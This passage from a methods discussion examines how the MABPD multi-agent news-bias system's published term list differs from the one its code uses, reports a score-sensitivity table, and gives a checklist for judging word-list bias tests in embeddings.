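*MABPD* (Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a published list can differ from the one in use. In its system, several language-model agents debate whether a piece of news is biased, and one agent consults a list of loaded terms. The running program uses 793 terms, but the data files contain only 449 of them. Another 342 are in the source code, and the remaining two are duplicates that differ only in capitalisation. The paper explains this, so readers at least know where to find the terms missing from the data files.

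The paper also includes a sensitivity report, which is still rare. Each term has a bias score, and the program picks the highest-scoring term in a sentence as evidence. Joshi and colleagues simplified the scores step by step and reran the search on 1,173 sentences that contained at least one term.

| Scores | Sentences with the same evidence as before |
|---|---|
| 19 different values reduced to 8 | 99.7% |
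| Reduced to 4 | 96.7% |
| Removed entirely | 90.7% |

This gives a clear, repeatable answer about whether the exact scores matter, but little information about whether the list contains the right terms. A sentence with only one listed term will usually keep the same evidence whatever the scores are, so high percentages are likely. Also, 336 of the 449 published terms occur in none of the dataset's 4,121 sentences, so the data can't show how well those terms work. For a bias test, the equivalent report should vary the words themselves and give the lowest d, the highest d, and the gap between them.

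### A checklist for judging someone else's result

| Question | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| What concept are the words meant to represent? | The list has a label but no definition |
| Can a reader see every word? | The paper prints only a few examples |
| Does each word fit, in the sense that the text mostly uses? | *Cricket* is on an insect list, but the text is about sport |
| Does a target word also belong to an attribute group? | *Mom* is on a list for housework in a test of gender |
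| Are opposing sets similar in frequency? | The paper gives no counts, or one set is much rarer |
| How many seed words are behind a long list? | A tiny p-value rests on eight seed words and their neighbours |
| Where did the neighbours come from? | The program searched the embedding under test |
| Who removed words, and when? | The builder removed them after seeing the scores |
| Does the paper report the gap and the individual scores? | It reports only d and p |
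| Did anyone try a different list? | The only robustness check is a permutation test |
| Do control words behave differently? | There are none |
| Do human ratings support the list for this kind of word? | The ratings cover names, but the study is about occupations |
| What does the conclusion cover? | It describes people or an application, but the study tested only word vectors |
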